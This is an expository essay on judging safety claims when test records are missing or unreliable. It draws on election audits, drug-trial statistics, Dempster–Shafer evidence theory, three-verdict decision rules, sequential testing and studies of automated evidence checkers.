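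Counting every missing patient as a failure can favor a new drug when a trial compares it with an old one, so the rule is less cautious than it looks. Suppose 100 patients take the new drug and 100 take the old one. Treatment succeeds for 72 of the 90 patients measured on the new drug and 66 of the 75 measured on the old one. Among measured patients, the new drug does worse, at 80% against 88%. If researchers count the missing patients as failures, the new drug does better, at 72% against 66%, because more patients are missing from the old drug's group.

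In the worst case for the new drug, all the missing patients on it failed and all those on the old drug succeeded, giving success rates of 72% for the new drug and 91% for the old. The new drug could be anywhere from 19 points worse to 16 points better. The width of that range, 35 points, is the sum of the shares of patients missing from the two groups. The National Research Council panel's signs that missing data have ruined a trial include unequal dropout and a missing share two or three times as large as the difference in success rates.

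Election auditors have a method that treats missing evidence as counting against a claim. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, and otherwise they count every ballot. To draw at random, they need a manifest that lists the ballot containers and how many ballots each one holds. Manifests are sometimes wrong, so the auditors may look for the 142nd ballot in the 89th container and find that the container holds only 140.

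Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose that auditors treat a ballot they cannot find as the worst possible ballot. In one common kind of audit, this is a ballot with a valid vote for every losing candidate. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that voters cast no more than 24,000. Auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and count any number above 22,371 as one of these "evil zombie" ballots. In a sample of 400, about 27 draws would be zombies for this reason alone.

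Bañuelos and Stark found that auditors need to assume the worst only about the ballots they draw and cannot find, not about all 1,629 that might be missing from the list. If each unlisted ballot were put into one of the manifest's empty slots, every ballot would have an equal chance of selection, as it would with a perfect list. Auditors who draw an empty slot record the worst possible vote instead of the real one, which can only weaken the evidence for the reported winner.

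The method needs an upper limit on the number of ballots cast. If the missing ballots alone could change the outcome, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full check of the manifest. *MERGE* (2024) uses the same rule in a system for voting at remote locations, where paper ballots can arrive late or get lost in the mail.

Election auditors can count missing ballots against the reported winner, and a certifier who spot-checks a maker's test reports could similarly count a report as a failure if the maker cannot produce it. However, if the reported winner really won, a few missing ballots can at most trigger a full hand count, which will confirm the result if the remaining ballots are sound. Certifiers often have no comparable way to settle whether a product meets its target when it falls short only because of missing reports.

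### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to support a decision. An estimate that the poverty rate is between 11% and 31.5%, for example, is not much help to a government. The National Research Council panel was also wary of giving extreme assumptions too much influence. It thought researchers could reasonably keep their main conclusion if only fairly extreme assumptions would overturn it.

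Manski replies that the width reflects how much the data leave open, and that anyone who wants a narrower answer should have to defend the assumption that produces it. People who disagree about the assumptions can also all accept the bounds as a starting point. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski adds that better data can make it easier to reach conclusions that are both strong and credible.

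If someone needs a single number without making assumptions, Manski suggests the midpoint of the range, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For the 1,000-run batch the midpoint is 2.9%, although there is no particular reason to think this is the most likely value. A certifier usually needs to know only whether the whole range lies on one side of the limit, which doesn't require a single number.

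The complaint about width is weaker in certification than in economics, because a maker can often repair a recorder and repeat the tests, while a survey agency cannot force families to disclose their income. The panel's advice only helps someone who knows which assumptions are extreme. Fifty failures in 50 missing runs would be an extreme guess if a clerk lost the reports, but a reasonable one if the product's crashes stop the recorder. The complaint has more force when nobody can repeat the observations, as with accident records from years of past use. A certifier may then have to choose between accepting an assumption nobody can check and leaving the question open for good.

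### One probability or a range

A more basic Bayesian objection is that someone who has to act needs to know how probable the claim is, which a range from 0.4% to 5.4% doesn't show. The certifier probably has some idea why the records are missing and should use it. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 90% chance that a clerk lost the reports at random and a 10% chance that crashes stopped the recorder, in which case all 50 missing runs were failures. The probability that the batch met the limit is then about 90%, and its expected failure rate is 0.92%.

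Manski accepts that this reasoning is sound as an account of one person's beliefs. But the result depends heavily on the 10%. If the certifier had started with 12%, the expected failure rate would be 1.02%, which is over the limit. The recorded runs give no reason to prefer either figure, and neither would more runs with the same recorder. A colleague who had read the same file just as carefully might start with 50%. The National Research Council panel considers averaging over the possibilities appropriate when there is reliable prior information about the gaps. That condition seems sensible, because it would allow averaging by an engineer who has investigated a hundred failures of the same recorder but not by a certifier with only a hunch.

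A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight. The balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence determines the probability, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes thought that it always adds weight. A certifier might be 90% confident in one product because of a guess about a recorder, and 90% confident in another because of thousands of well-documented runs. The probabilities are equal, but the second is based on far more evidence. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

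Some philosophers allow a person with little evidence to hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends using the width of that range as a measure of weight, an approach Henry Kyburg suggested. It suits missing data fairly well, since recovering a lost record narrows the range. It fits less well when a certifier learns that 50 reports counted as passes are blank, because the certifier then has more relevant knowledge but also a wider range.

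A certifier can use both a range and a single probability. The range is useful because the people who rely on a certificate may not share the certifier's guess about the recorder. If one reasonable guess leads to a pass and another to a fail, the maker hasn't demonstrated the claim, and the range makes this visible. A single probability is more useful for deciding whether people may use the product while the maker looks for the missing records.

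## How unreliable data can make a product look safe

Even if a certifier recovers every missing record, some of the records may be wrong. Errors can push a result in either direction, but many common ones make the groups being compared look more alike than they are. If patients in a drug trial forget to take their pills, the drug has less chance to help or harm them. If nurses overlook side effects, both groups look healthier and the gap between them narrows. A company trying to show that its drug works has good reason to prevent these errors because they would hide the benefit, but a company trying to show that its drug does no extra harm gains from them.

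### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

The benefit an applicant gets from sloppy work depends on what the study has to prove. In a *proof of hazard*, researchers assume that the product does no extra harm unless the data strongly contradict that assumption. In a *proof of safety*, they start by assuming that the extra harm exceeds a stated margin, and the applicant needs data strong enough to refute that. The margin is necessary because no finite study can show that the extra harm is exactly zero.

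Liu writes out both versions in *Rethinking Statistical Approaches to Evaluating Drug Safety*. *R* is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk with the comparison treatment.

| | Starting assumption | What the data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of hazard | *R* is 1 or less | *R* is above 1 |
| Proof of safety | *R* is above 1 + margin | *R* is 1 + margin or less |

Liu's illustrative margin of 0.5 tolerates up to 50% more risk. Researchers can run both tests by calculating a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values of *R* consistent with the data. They have proved a hazard if the whole interval lies above 1, and safety if the whole interval lies below 1.5. An interval from 1.1 to 1.4 proves both, because the extra risk is real but tolerable, while an interval from 0.8 to 2 proves neither.

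Such an interval can include serious harm, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In a trial of 2,586 patients, the researchers claimed that the drug had caused no excess of serious clots during the first 18 months. The interval for that period included 1, but Liu points out that it ran up to 2.15, so the data were compatible with more than twice the risk.

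In the 1960s, researchers in Puerto Rico randomly assigned about 10,000 women to the contraceptive pill or to another contraceptive. Nine of the 5,000 women in the pill group developed blood clots, compared with eight of the 5,000 in the other group. People often cited this trial as a reason to doubt several other studies that had linked the pill to clots. In *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985), the philosopher Deborah Mayo calculated that if the pill caused two extra cases per 10,000 women, a trial like this would show a difference this small or smaller about half the time. The result was good evidence only against a much larger effect, of around two extra cases per 1,000. Ruling out one extra case per 10,000 would have taken about a million women in each group.

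Researchers who treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety can most easily get the answer they want by doing a small study. *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs…”* calls this a perverse incentive in criticizing a comparison of steroid treatments. The American workplace safety regulator tried to remove the incentive in 1980. According to *Sample size in occupational mortality studies*, the regulator said it would consider studies that found no excess cancer only if they were large enough to have detected a 50% increase.

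Requiring proof of safety removes the incentive more directly, because a small study produces a wide interval and the applicant fails to refute the assumption of harm. Meeting the requirement can also take a lot of data. The biostatistician Irwin Bross argued in 1985 that proving safety is much harder than proving hazard, and Steven Millard continued the discussion in the same journal two years later. Part of the difficulty is that a harmless product sits only one margin's width below the limit, so a study has to be precise to show that the product falls below it. A dangerous product can exceed the limit many times over, and then even a small study will reveal the danger.

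After a port in New Zealand dumped 47,000 cubic metres of dredged sand offshore, ecologists counted seaweeds and animals on a reef, at six sites in the sand's path and six further away. Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, set the margin at half the natural variation and ran both tests. They could show neither that the sand had done harm nor that it hadn't. Even if the sand had no effect, they would have needed about 80 sites in each group for an 87% chance of proving it safe.

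Some regulators now require proof of safety. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, if simpler tests fail to rule out a risk from a pesticide, field studies start from the assumption that it harms bees. The usual test also flags differences too small to matter when studies are very large. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, which deals with genetically modified plants, objects to the name "proof of hazard" for this test because many differences between plants are harmless to people.

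### When half the patients take the wrong drug

When an applicant must prove a product is safe, random noise in the data makes approval harder, but errors that shrink the measured difference in harm between the new product and the old one can still help the applicant. Suppose an old drug harms 10% of patients and a new one harms 16%. The regulator allows an increase of at most 4 percentage points, so the new drug should fail.

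Suppose half the patients in the new-drug group actually take the old drug, and the researchers don't notice. The harm rate in that group will be halfway between 10% and 16%, or 13%. The expected difference falls from 6 points to 3, which is below the margin of 4. The table shows typical 95% intervals for the difference, in percentage points. The drug passes if its whole interval lies below 4.

| Patients in each group | Everyone takes the assigned drug | Half the new-drug group takes the old drug | Chance that the mixed-up trial passes the drug |
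|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 5.3 to 6.7 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 88% |

A small trial with this mix-up is usually inconclusive, but in a large one the drug usually passes. Adding patients narrows the interval around 3 points, when the true value is 6.

Researchers often analyse patients in the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to take. When patients switch between the drugs, this makes any difference between the groups harder to detect. That is cautious in a trial meant to show a benefit, but in a trial meant to show similarity it can make a worse drug look equivalent. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells companies not to ignore switches in this way and discourages them from routinely leaving out patients who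 broke the trial's rules. One remaining option is to estimate what would have happened if nobody had switched, but those outcomes are missing, so the estimate depends on assumptions that the trial can't check.

Careless recording can have the same effect as swapped drugs. If staff miss half of the harms in both groups, the recorded rates are 5% and 8%, again 3 points apart. The ratio doesn't change, since 8% is still 60% more than 5%, so a regulator who looked at relative risk would do better here. Dropout can also shrink the difference, depending on how researchers estimate the missing results. The European Medicines Agency warns against methods that draw the missing results in both groups from the same distribution, because they make the groups look more alike.

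Some errors instead make a new drug look less safe than it is. If doctors know who is taking it and watch those patients more closely, they may record extra side effects and exaggerate its harm. And if the new drug is safer than the old one, errors that shrink the measured difference between them understate its advantage. Nobody knows in advance which drug is safer. Under the European draft, companies should therefore plan mainly for the case in which the new one is worse, where a false pass is more likely.

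### Could the trial have found a difference?

Drug regulators meet this problem most often in *non-inferiority trials*, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. (An *equivalence trial* aims to show that it is neither worse nor better by more than the margin.) Companies run non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Most test how well a drug works, but companies can use the same design to show that side effects are not much more common than with the established treatment.

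Two drugs will look equally good in a trial where neither of them works. Regulators therefore ask whether the trial had *assay sensitivity*, which the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a real difference has demonstrated this ability. If a trial finds no difference, the FDA looks for evidence that similar past trials reliably distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and that the researchers ran the new trial well, with similar patients who took their medicine.

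In depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, good trials often fail to show that an effective drug beats a placebo. So if a new antidepressant matches an old one in a trial, the old one may have had no visible effect in that trial.

The margin also depends on past trials. If the old drug beat a placebo by 10 to 16 points in earlier trials, a new drug that is 10 points worse might do nothing. For this situation, the European Medicines Agency gives the example of a 4-point margin, which preserves at least 60% of the old drug's benefit. The calculation assumes the old drug still works as well as it did in those trials, which may be false if the patients or their other treatments have changed.

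Researchers can rely less on history by adding a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect of that size. For side effects, the FDA says that a study meant to show that a drug lacks some harmful effect should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause it. Companies have done this when checking whether new drugs disturb the heart's rhythm. Some volunteers take moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens one interval on a heart tracing. If the researchers can't detect that change, their failure to find one with the new drug means little. Evenflo could have similarly checked its booster-seat test by using it on a seat that everyone agreed was dangerous.

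The statistician Stephen Senn doubts that a trial without such a check can ever establish similarity as firmly as another trial can establish a difference. In *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, Senn (1993) imagines someone who thinks two treatments are equally likely to be equivalent or different, and that there is a 50% chance the trial could detect any difference. Suppose a capable trial always detects a real difference, and an incapable one reports a difference 5% of the time whatever the truth. If the trial finds a difference, the probability that the treatments differ rises from 50% to 91%, but if it finds none, the probability that they are equivalent rises only to 67%.

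Adding patients can't raise that figure, because the doubt is about whether the trial could work at all. Senn's model is crude, as he says, and treats every trial as either capable or incapable of detecting a difference. A successful placebo comparison would reduce the doubt considerably but not remove it, since a trial that can tell a drug from a placebo may still miss a smaller difference between two drugs.

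Blinding gives less protection in trials meant to show equivalence than in other trials. Assessors who don't know which patients took which drug can't favour one drug, but as Senn notes, they can still push the result towards equivalence, for instance by giving everyone similar scores. According to the FDA, companies also have less incentive to prevent errors that hide differences when they hope to find none. They still have a strong reason to measure precisely, because noise widens the confidence interval and can keep the trial from showing equivalence, but they have less reason to make sure that patients take the right pills.

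### Discounting a source

When a certifier can't repair a doubtful source, they have to decide how much to rely on it. Glenn Shafer described a way to do this in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Suppose a laboratory's report supports the claim that a valve is safe to degree 0.9, and the certifier trusts the laboratory to degree 0.5. Shafer's method multiplies the two numbers to give the claim support of 0.45. The remaining 0.55 supports neither safety nor danger, because doubt about the laboratory is not evidence that the valve is dangerous.

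Shafer attaches two numbers to each claim. *Belief* is the total support the evidence gives the claim, which is 0.45 for the claim that the valve is safe. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the total support for the opposite claim. Nothing in the report supports the claim that the valve is dangerous, so the plausibility of safety is 1.0. The gap between 0.45 and 1.0 measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. With an ordinary probability, a 45% chance that the valve is safe would imply a 55% chance that it isn't.

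The method requires someone to assign a number to how far the laboratory can be trusted. A certifier who has compared 200 of a laboratory's reports with later inspections may have a good basis for choosing 0.5, but for a new laboratory the number may be a guess. A Bayesian can handle the problem without Shafer's theory by treating the laboratory's reliability as another uncertain fact, but this requires a starting probability that the valve is safe.

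Shafer's theory combines independent sources with a rule developed by the statistician Arthur Dempster, which can give strange results when sources conflict. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of a concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the combined belief in a tumour is 100%, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. If the analyst first discounts the doctors' opinions by treating each doctor as 50% reliable, belief in a tumour falls below 1%, with about a third each for meningitis and concussion and a third not assigned to any particular diagnosis. Discounting matters most when sources contradict each other, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

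Medical reviewers more often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as a risk of bias or an imprecise result. In the trial where half the new-drug group took the old drug, reviewers who learned of the mix-up would lower the rating for bias. If the trial had only 1,000 patients in each group, they would probably lower it for imprecision too, because the interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8 points, which includes the margin of 4. The estimate would still be 3 points, and the lower rating would mean that reviewers were less certain of it, not that they had found the drug to be dangerous.

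That restraint is sensible when nobody knows the direction of the bias. Here the direction is clear, and a reader who saw only "3 points, low certainty" would not learn that the true figure is probably higher. A certifier who knows about the mix-up should report it and work out how large the difference could have been without it. If half the patients switched at random, doubling the estimate is a reasonable correction.

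### When weak evidence adds up

Poor evidence is still some evidence, so a certifier should give the applicant credit for it. A certifier who threw out every imperfect study would often have nothing left. In Shafer's method, a report from a half-trusted laboratory raises belief in safety from 0 to 0.45. It is harder to decide how much credit several such reports deserve together.

Like weak tests, doubtful reports can together provide strong evidence if their faults are independent. If five laboratories each supply a report that supports safety to degree 0.45, belief in safety rises to about 0.95, because the remaining 0.55 raised to the fifth power is about 0.05. But if one laboratory writes all five reports using a single pressure gauge that has a 0.5 chance of working, belief in safety can't rise above 0.5.

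Pooling clinical trials also tends to cancel chance errors, but it does not cancel a fault the trials share. The 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs added up to strong evidence because most of them were inconclusive through chance. If half the new-drug patients took the old drug in each of twenty trials with 1,000 patients per group, the pooled result would resemble the 20,000-patient row in the table, and the dangerous drug would probably pass. A certifier who receives several favourable studies therefore needs to know whether they used the same instruments, the same pass mark or the same company's staff.

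Poor evidence is no better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. If the half-trusted laboratory had reported that the valve was dangerous, with support of 0.9, belief in danger would be 0.45 and the plausibility of safety would still be 0.55. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) gives the example of an unexpected side effect that had only a 1% chance of being real before the trial. A statistically significant trial result (p = 0.03) raises that chance to at most 10%. A regulator who banned the drug on that result alone would probably be acting on a false alarm. If earlier evidence had put the chance at 25%, the same result could raise it to as much as 78%.

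In the abstract of the paper on Vioxx, Liu treats unproven safety as proven danger, saying that the proof-of-safety approach can prove that the drug carries excessive risk. The analysis in the paper supports a weaker conclusion, that the data had not ruled out an increase of more than 50%. (Other evidence did show that Vioxx was harmful.)

A flawed study can refute a safety claim when its flaws would have favoured the product. GRADE similarly lets reviewers raise the rating of some studies without random assignment if the likely biases would tend to hide the effect that the researchers found. Suppose the large trial with the mixed-up drugs had found an excess of 5 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 5.6. The regulator could reject the new drug without waiting for a better trial, because patients who took the safer drug by mistake would have made the new one look less harmful than it is.

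## A decision rule with three outcomes

A certifier who has allowed for missing and unreliable records still has to turn the rest into a verdict. One way to do this starts with two lists of conditions, which the certifier draws up before looking at the results. Write C for the claim at issue. List S contains conditions that are together sufficient for C, so if all of them hold, C is true. List N contains necessary conditions, all of which must hold if C is true. The rule is:

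1. Accept C if sound evidence establishes every condition in S.
2. Reject C if sound evidence refutes any condition in N.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined.

For this purpose, evidence for a claim is sound if the method that produced it would rarely have given the same result if the claim were false. A test can meet that standard for one result but not the other. For example, failing an easy crash test is good evidence that a seat is unsafe, but passing it is little evidence that the seat is safe.

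Suppose the claim is that a car can stop from 100 km/h within 60 metres on any wet or dry road, with any load up to its maximum. List S might contain two conditions: the fully loaded car stops within 60 metres on a wet track, and no other permitted load or road gives a longer stopping distance. Together they imply the claim. List N would include the first condition, along with the condition that the empty car stops within 60 metres on a dry track.

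The second condition in S is not necessary for C. If engineers find that a half-loaded car needs 58 metres to stop in the wet while a full one needs 55, they have refuted that condition, but C may still be true. Failing to establish S therefore doesn't refute C. Satisfying N doesn't establish C either, since almost any car can stop in 60 metres when it is empty and the road is dry. But if this car needs 70 metres under those conditions, C is false, however well the car did in other tests.

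Makers and critics who argue from ignorance both ignore this asymmetry. The maker treats the lack of a refutation of N as proof of S, and the critic treats the lack of a proof of S as a refutation of N.

If the lists are right and the evidence is sound, the first two instructions can never both apply, because S implies C and C implies N. If both seem to apply, there is a mistake in a test or a list. The automated checker described in *LASER* (2026) returns "unknown" for such conflicts, but labels them internally to distinguish them from ordinary gaps. A certifier should also distinguish them, because a conflict requires rechecking the tests already done, while a gap requires new ones.

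### The rule for numerical limits

The certifier can apply the rule to a claim that some quantity lies within a limit by comparing the quantity's range of uncertainty with that limit. The certifier accepts the claim if the whole range lies inside the limit, rejects it if the whole range lies outside, and otherwise leaves it undetermined. Esteves, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) call this a region-based test in *Logical coherence in Bayesian simultaneous three-way hypothesis tests*.

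For example, the claim might be that a batch of 1,000 test runs had a failure rate below 1%. The claim is only about this batch, so there is no sampling error. Counting the missing runs first as successes and then as failures gives the lowest and highest possible failure rates.

| Recorded failures | Missing runs | Possible failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.4% to 5.4% | Undetermined |
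| 4 | 5 | 0.4% to 0.9% | Accept |
| 12 | 50 | 1.2% to 6.2% | Reject |

The first and third batches have the same number of missing runs. In the third, the recorded failures already exceed the limit, so the claim would fail even if every missing run had succeeded.

When a claim is about the product itself, the certifier also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose all 1,000 records survive and the certifier wants 95% confidence before either accepting or rejecting. The certifier then accepts the claim if there are four or fewer failures, rejects it if there are 16 or more, and otherwise leaves it undetermined. Even a product that fails on only 0.5% of runs, half the limit, would get an undetermined verdict about 56% of the time.

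### Why losing evidence cannot produce an acceptance

Under this rule, removing evidence can never turn another verdict into an acceptance, as long as the certifier knows the evidence is missing.

Suppose a batch of *n* runs has *f* recorded failures and *m* missing runs. Its highest possible failure rate is (*f* + *m*)/*n*. Losing the record of a success raises *m* by one, so the highest possible rate goes up. Losing the record of a failure also raises *m* by one but lowers *f* by one, so the rate stays the same. The certifier accepts a batch only when this rate is below the limit, so a batch that didn't qualify before losing a record won't qualify afterwards.

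The same reasoning works for claims without numbers. The certifier accepts C only if C is true in every possible state of affairs that fits the evidence. Removing evidence can add possibilities but can't take any away. If C is true in all the possibilities that remain after the removal, it was also true in all the possibilities before it, so the certifier would already have accepted C.

Losing evidence can still turn a rejection into an undetermined verdict. If the maker of the third batch loses three failure records, the batch has nine recorded failures and 53 missing runs. The range becomes 0.9% to 6.2%, which includes the limit.

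*Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this property for software testing. Many software projects run automatic jobs after each code change, and which jobs are due depends on the change. Zhang's checker works out which jobs were due from the project's instructions, keeps a fixed list of the records collected, and authorises a result only when the evidence for every requirement is complete and satisfactory.

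Zhang also points out that the proof assumes new information will never undo something the checker has already established, an assumption that is easy to overlook. If a certifier presumes that every laboratory is competent until an inspector reports otherwise, a maker could win acceptance by losing the inspector's report. To prevent this, the certifier has to put the laboratory's competence on list S, where it needs evidence like everything else.

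### When nobody records the gap

The protection disappears if the certifier doesn't know what is missing. If the maker of the first batch doesn't mention the 50 missing runs, its file contains four failures in 950 runs, and the certifier accepts the claim. The maker of the third batch could delete its 12 failures and every sign of those runs, leaving a file of 938 runs with no failures.

Zhang tested deliberately weakened checkers on 31 constructed cases that a checker should block. One worked out which jobs were due from the surviving records, and wrongly authorised 12 of the 31 cases. Another assumed that a job was not due whenever this was unclear, and wrongly authorised three. The full checker made no mistakes on these cases, or on 14 others that a checker should authorise. Zhang also took a real run with 12 records and tried all 4,095 ways of withholding the contents of one or more of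 them, none of which led to authorisation.

Zhang applied the checker to 160 archived runs from six software projects. It was so strict that it authorised none of them, because the archives didn't show which version of the instructions had governed each run. The checker also can't detect whether someone removed a record before the list was made. Certifiers of physical products have the same problem unless manufacturers register their tests in advance.

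### How automated checkers handle silence

Several recent systems apply rules like this one to written claims. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use a language model to break a scientific claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. A second model compares each condition with the evidence. The claim is refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition and supported if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise, the result is "not enough information". For a set of medical questions, the paper uses a laxer rule, which answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none. A certifier who followed the laxer rule could approve a toy that had passed one of its five required tests and had not taken the other four.

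The strict rule got only about 40% of claims right on the SciFact benchmark. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the comparison with evidence, the system always gave its non-committal answer and scored 100%. When they forced it to give definite answers, it scored 0%. These scores imply that "not enough information" was the correct answer to every claim in the sample, so the full system had wrongly reached a definite verdict on about 60% of them. The errors came from the models' judgments about each condition, which the rule depends on, and not from the rule itself. The models often classified evidence as supporting or contradicting a claim when it did neither.

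Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, study which pieces of evidence could change a verdict. If a benefit requires both residency and employment, and the applicant is unemployed, a mistake about residency doesn't change the verdict. They trained a small language model to recognise evidence that could change the decision, and it was right in 68% of 207 test cases. Always answering that the evidence didn't matter would have scored 59%, so the model is not yet much help. But the question is useful to a certifier deciding which missing record to look for. After 12 recorded failures in the batch, there is no reason to look for the other 50 records.

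A checker can also make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence as refutation. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) compared encyclopedia articles written by AI models with Wikipedia and other sources. For articles by the model gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%. A checker with only two verdicts that made this mistake would have counted nearly 32% of the claims as false.

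The absence of a record sometimes settles a question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) considers whether any paper at a certain conference had a particular phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference's titles that lacks the phrase justifies answering "no". The top 20 search results don't justify that answer, and neither does a complete index of the main track alone. Similarly, an incident log that lists no fires is evidence that a product caused none only if somebody was required to log every fire.

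Without special instructions, the three language models in this study wrongly answered "no" to between 37% and 76% of the questions that the record didn't settle. Telling a model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt reduced this error but made the model leave more answerable questions open. In one model, wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but the share of answerable questions left open rose from 13% to 31%.

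An undetermined verdict can also hide a refutation. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines a fact-checking system in which a language model often refuted a claim, but a separate rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information". A certifier can avoid this confusion by recording the reason for every undetermined verdict.

### Testing until the answer is clear

The third outcome has a long history in statistics. During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into a problem while working for the US government's Statistical Research Group. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that this problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. After each observation in Wald's test, an inspector can accept the claim, reject it, or make another observation. According to Wald (1945), in *Sequential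 Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the test was most commonly used to decide whether to accept a batch of goods.

Suppose an inspector wants to tell good valves, which fail on 0.5% of demands, from bad ones, which fail on 1%, with a 5% risk of error either way. The inspector keeps a running likelihood ratio. Each success multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure halves it. The inspector accepts the valve when the ratio reaches 19, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing. A valve that never fails is accepted after 585 demands, and each failure adds about 138 more. A valve that fails its first five demands is rejected.

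On average the test takes about 1,700 demands for a good valve and 1,400 for a bad one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 3,100. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) notes that when the choice is between two exact values like these, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The rule of three requires only 300 demands without a failure, but about 78% of these good valves would fail at least once in 300 demands, so a certifier who rejected valves for a single failure would reject most of the good ones.

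Wald's inspector never has to stop with an undetermined verdict, because another observation is always available. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes later sequential tests that can reject their starting assumption but never accept it. If there is not yet enough evidence to reject it, the question stays open. A certifier could run two of these tests side by side, one starting from the assumption that the product is dangerous and the other from the assumption that it is safe. Rejecting the first assumption would establish the safety claim, rejecting the second would refute it, and until either happened the verdict would be undetermined.

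When the amount of data is fixed, statisticians can use agnostic tests. An ordinary test can only accept or reject, so with a small sample it can't keep the risks of both false acceptance and false rejection low. *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (2018) shows how to limit both by allowing a third answer, "remain in doubt". With little data, this becomes the usual answer. *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) counts remaining in doubt as an error too, but one that people know they are making.

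### Only two things can happen to the product

Having three verdicts may seem pointless, because a shop either sells the booster seat or doesn't, and customers can't tell an undetermined product from a rejected one if both stay off the shelves. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that checks written reasoning and has only two outcomes, certify and decline.

The objection confuses the verdict, which describes what the evidence has established, with the default action, which is what people do with the product while the verdict is undetermined. The same verdict can go with opposite defaults. For example, American shops could keep selling child seats that nobody had tested for side impact, while a new drug normally stays off the market until its maker has shown that it works. How regulators choose the default is a separate question, with its own tradeoffs and politics.

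The verdict also affects what people do next. A maker whose brake has failed a necessary test needs to redesign it, while a maker whose brake hasn't been tested needs to have it tested. If a certifier uses the word "refused" for both, a foreign regulator or a court may mistake a missing test for proof of a defect.

The objection does succeed in one kind of case, when nobody can obtain more evidence and the default is to treat the product as if it had been rejected. The third verdict then changes nothing for the maker, though it still describes more accurately what people know.

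### Probabilities and costs without verdicts

According to expected-utility theory, a person should choose the action with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. Someone who does this doesn't need a verdict.

Suppose a product is 90% likely to be safe. Selling it does 10 units of good if it is safe and 200 units of harm if it is dangerous, so the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and it should not be sold. A second product has the same probability of being safe and would do the same harm if dangerous, but it treats a disease that has no other treatment and does 30 units of good if safe. The expected result is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7, so it should be sold. The evidence may well leave the safety of both products undetermined, even though one should be sold and the other should not.

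The same arithmetic gives the value of more evidence. Consider again the test that detects 90% of dangerous products and never flags a safe one. If the first product goes on sale only after passing, the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7, compared with 0 for keeping it off the market. The test is therefore worth running if its price and the harm from waiting total less than 7 units. For the second product, testing before sale raises the expected result from 7 to 25, so the test is worth up to 18 units. If the price and the harm from waiting exceed the test's value, the certifier should act on the available evidence, even though the verdict will stay undetermined.

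Expected-utility reasoning is therefore a good way to choose a default action and decide when to stop testing. It can also produce three verdicts. Suppose that accepting a false claim carries a loss of 100, rejecting a true one a loss of 20, and leaving the question open a loss of 2 either way. Under a formula from Esteves and colleagues, the best policy is to accept the claim if its probability is above 98%, reject it if the probability is below 10%, and otherwise leave it undetermined. The middle range shrinks as the loss from leaving the question open grows, and it vanishes when that loss reaches about 17. If leaving the question open carried no loss, as Abdaljalil and colleagues assume, only certainty would justify a definite verdict.

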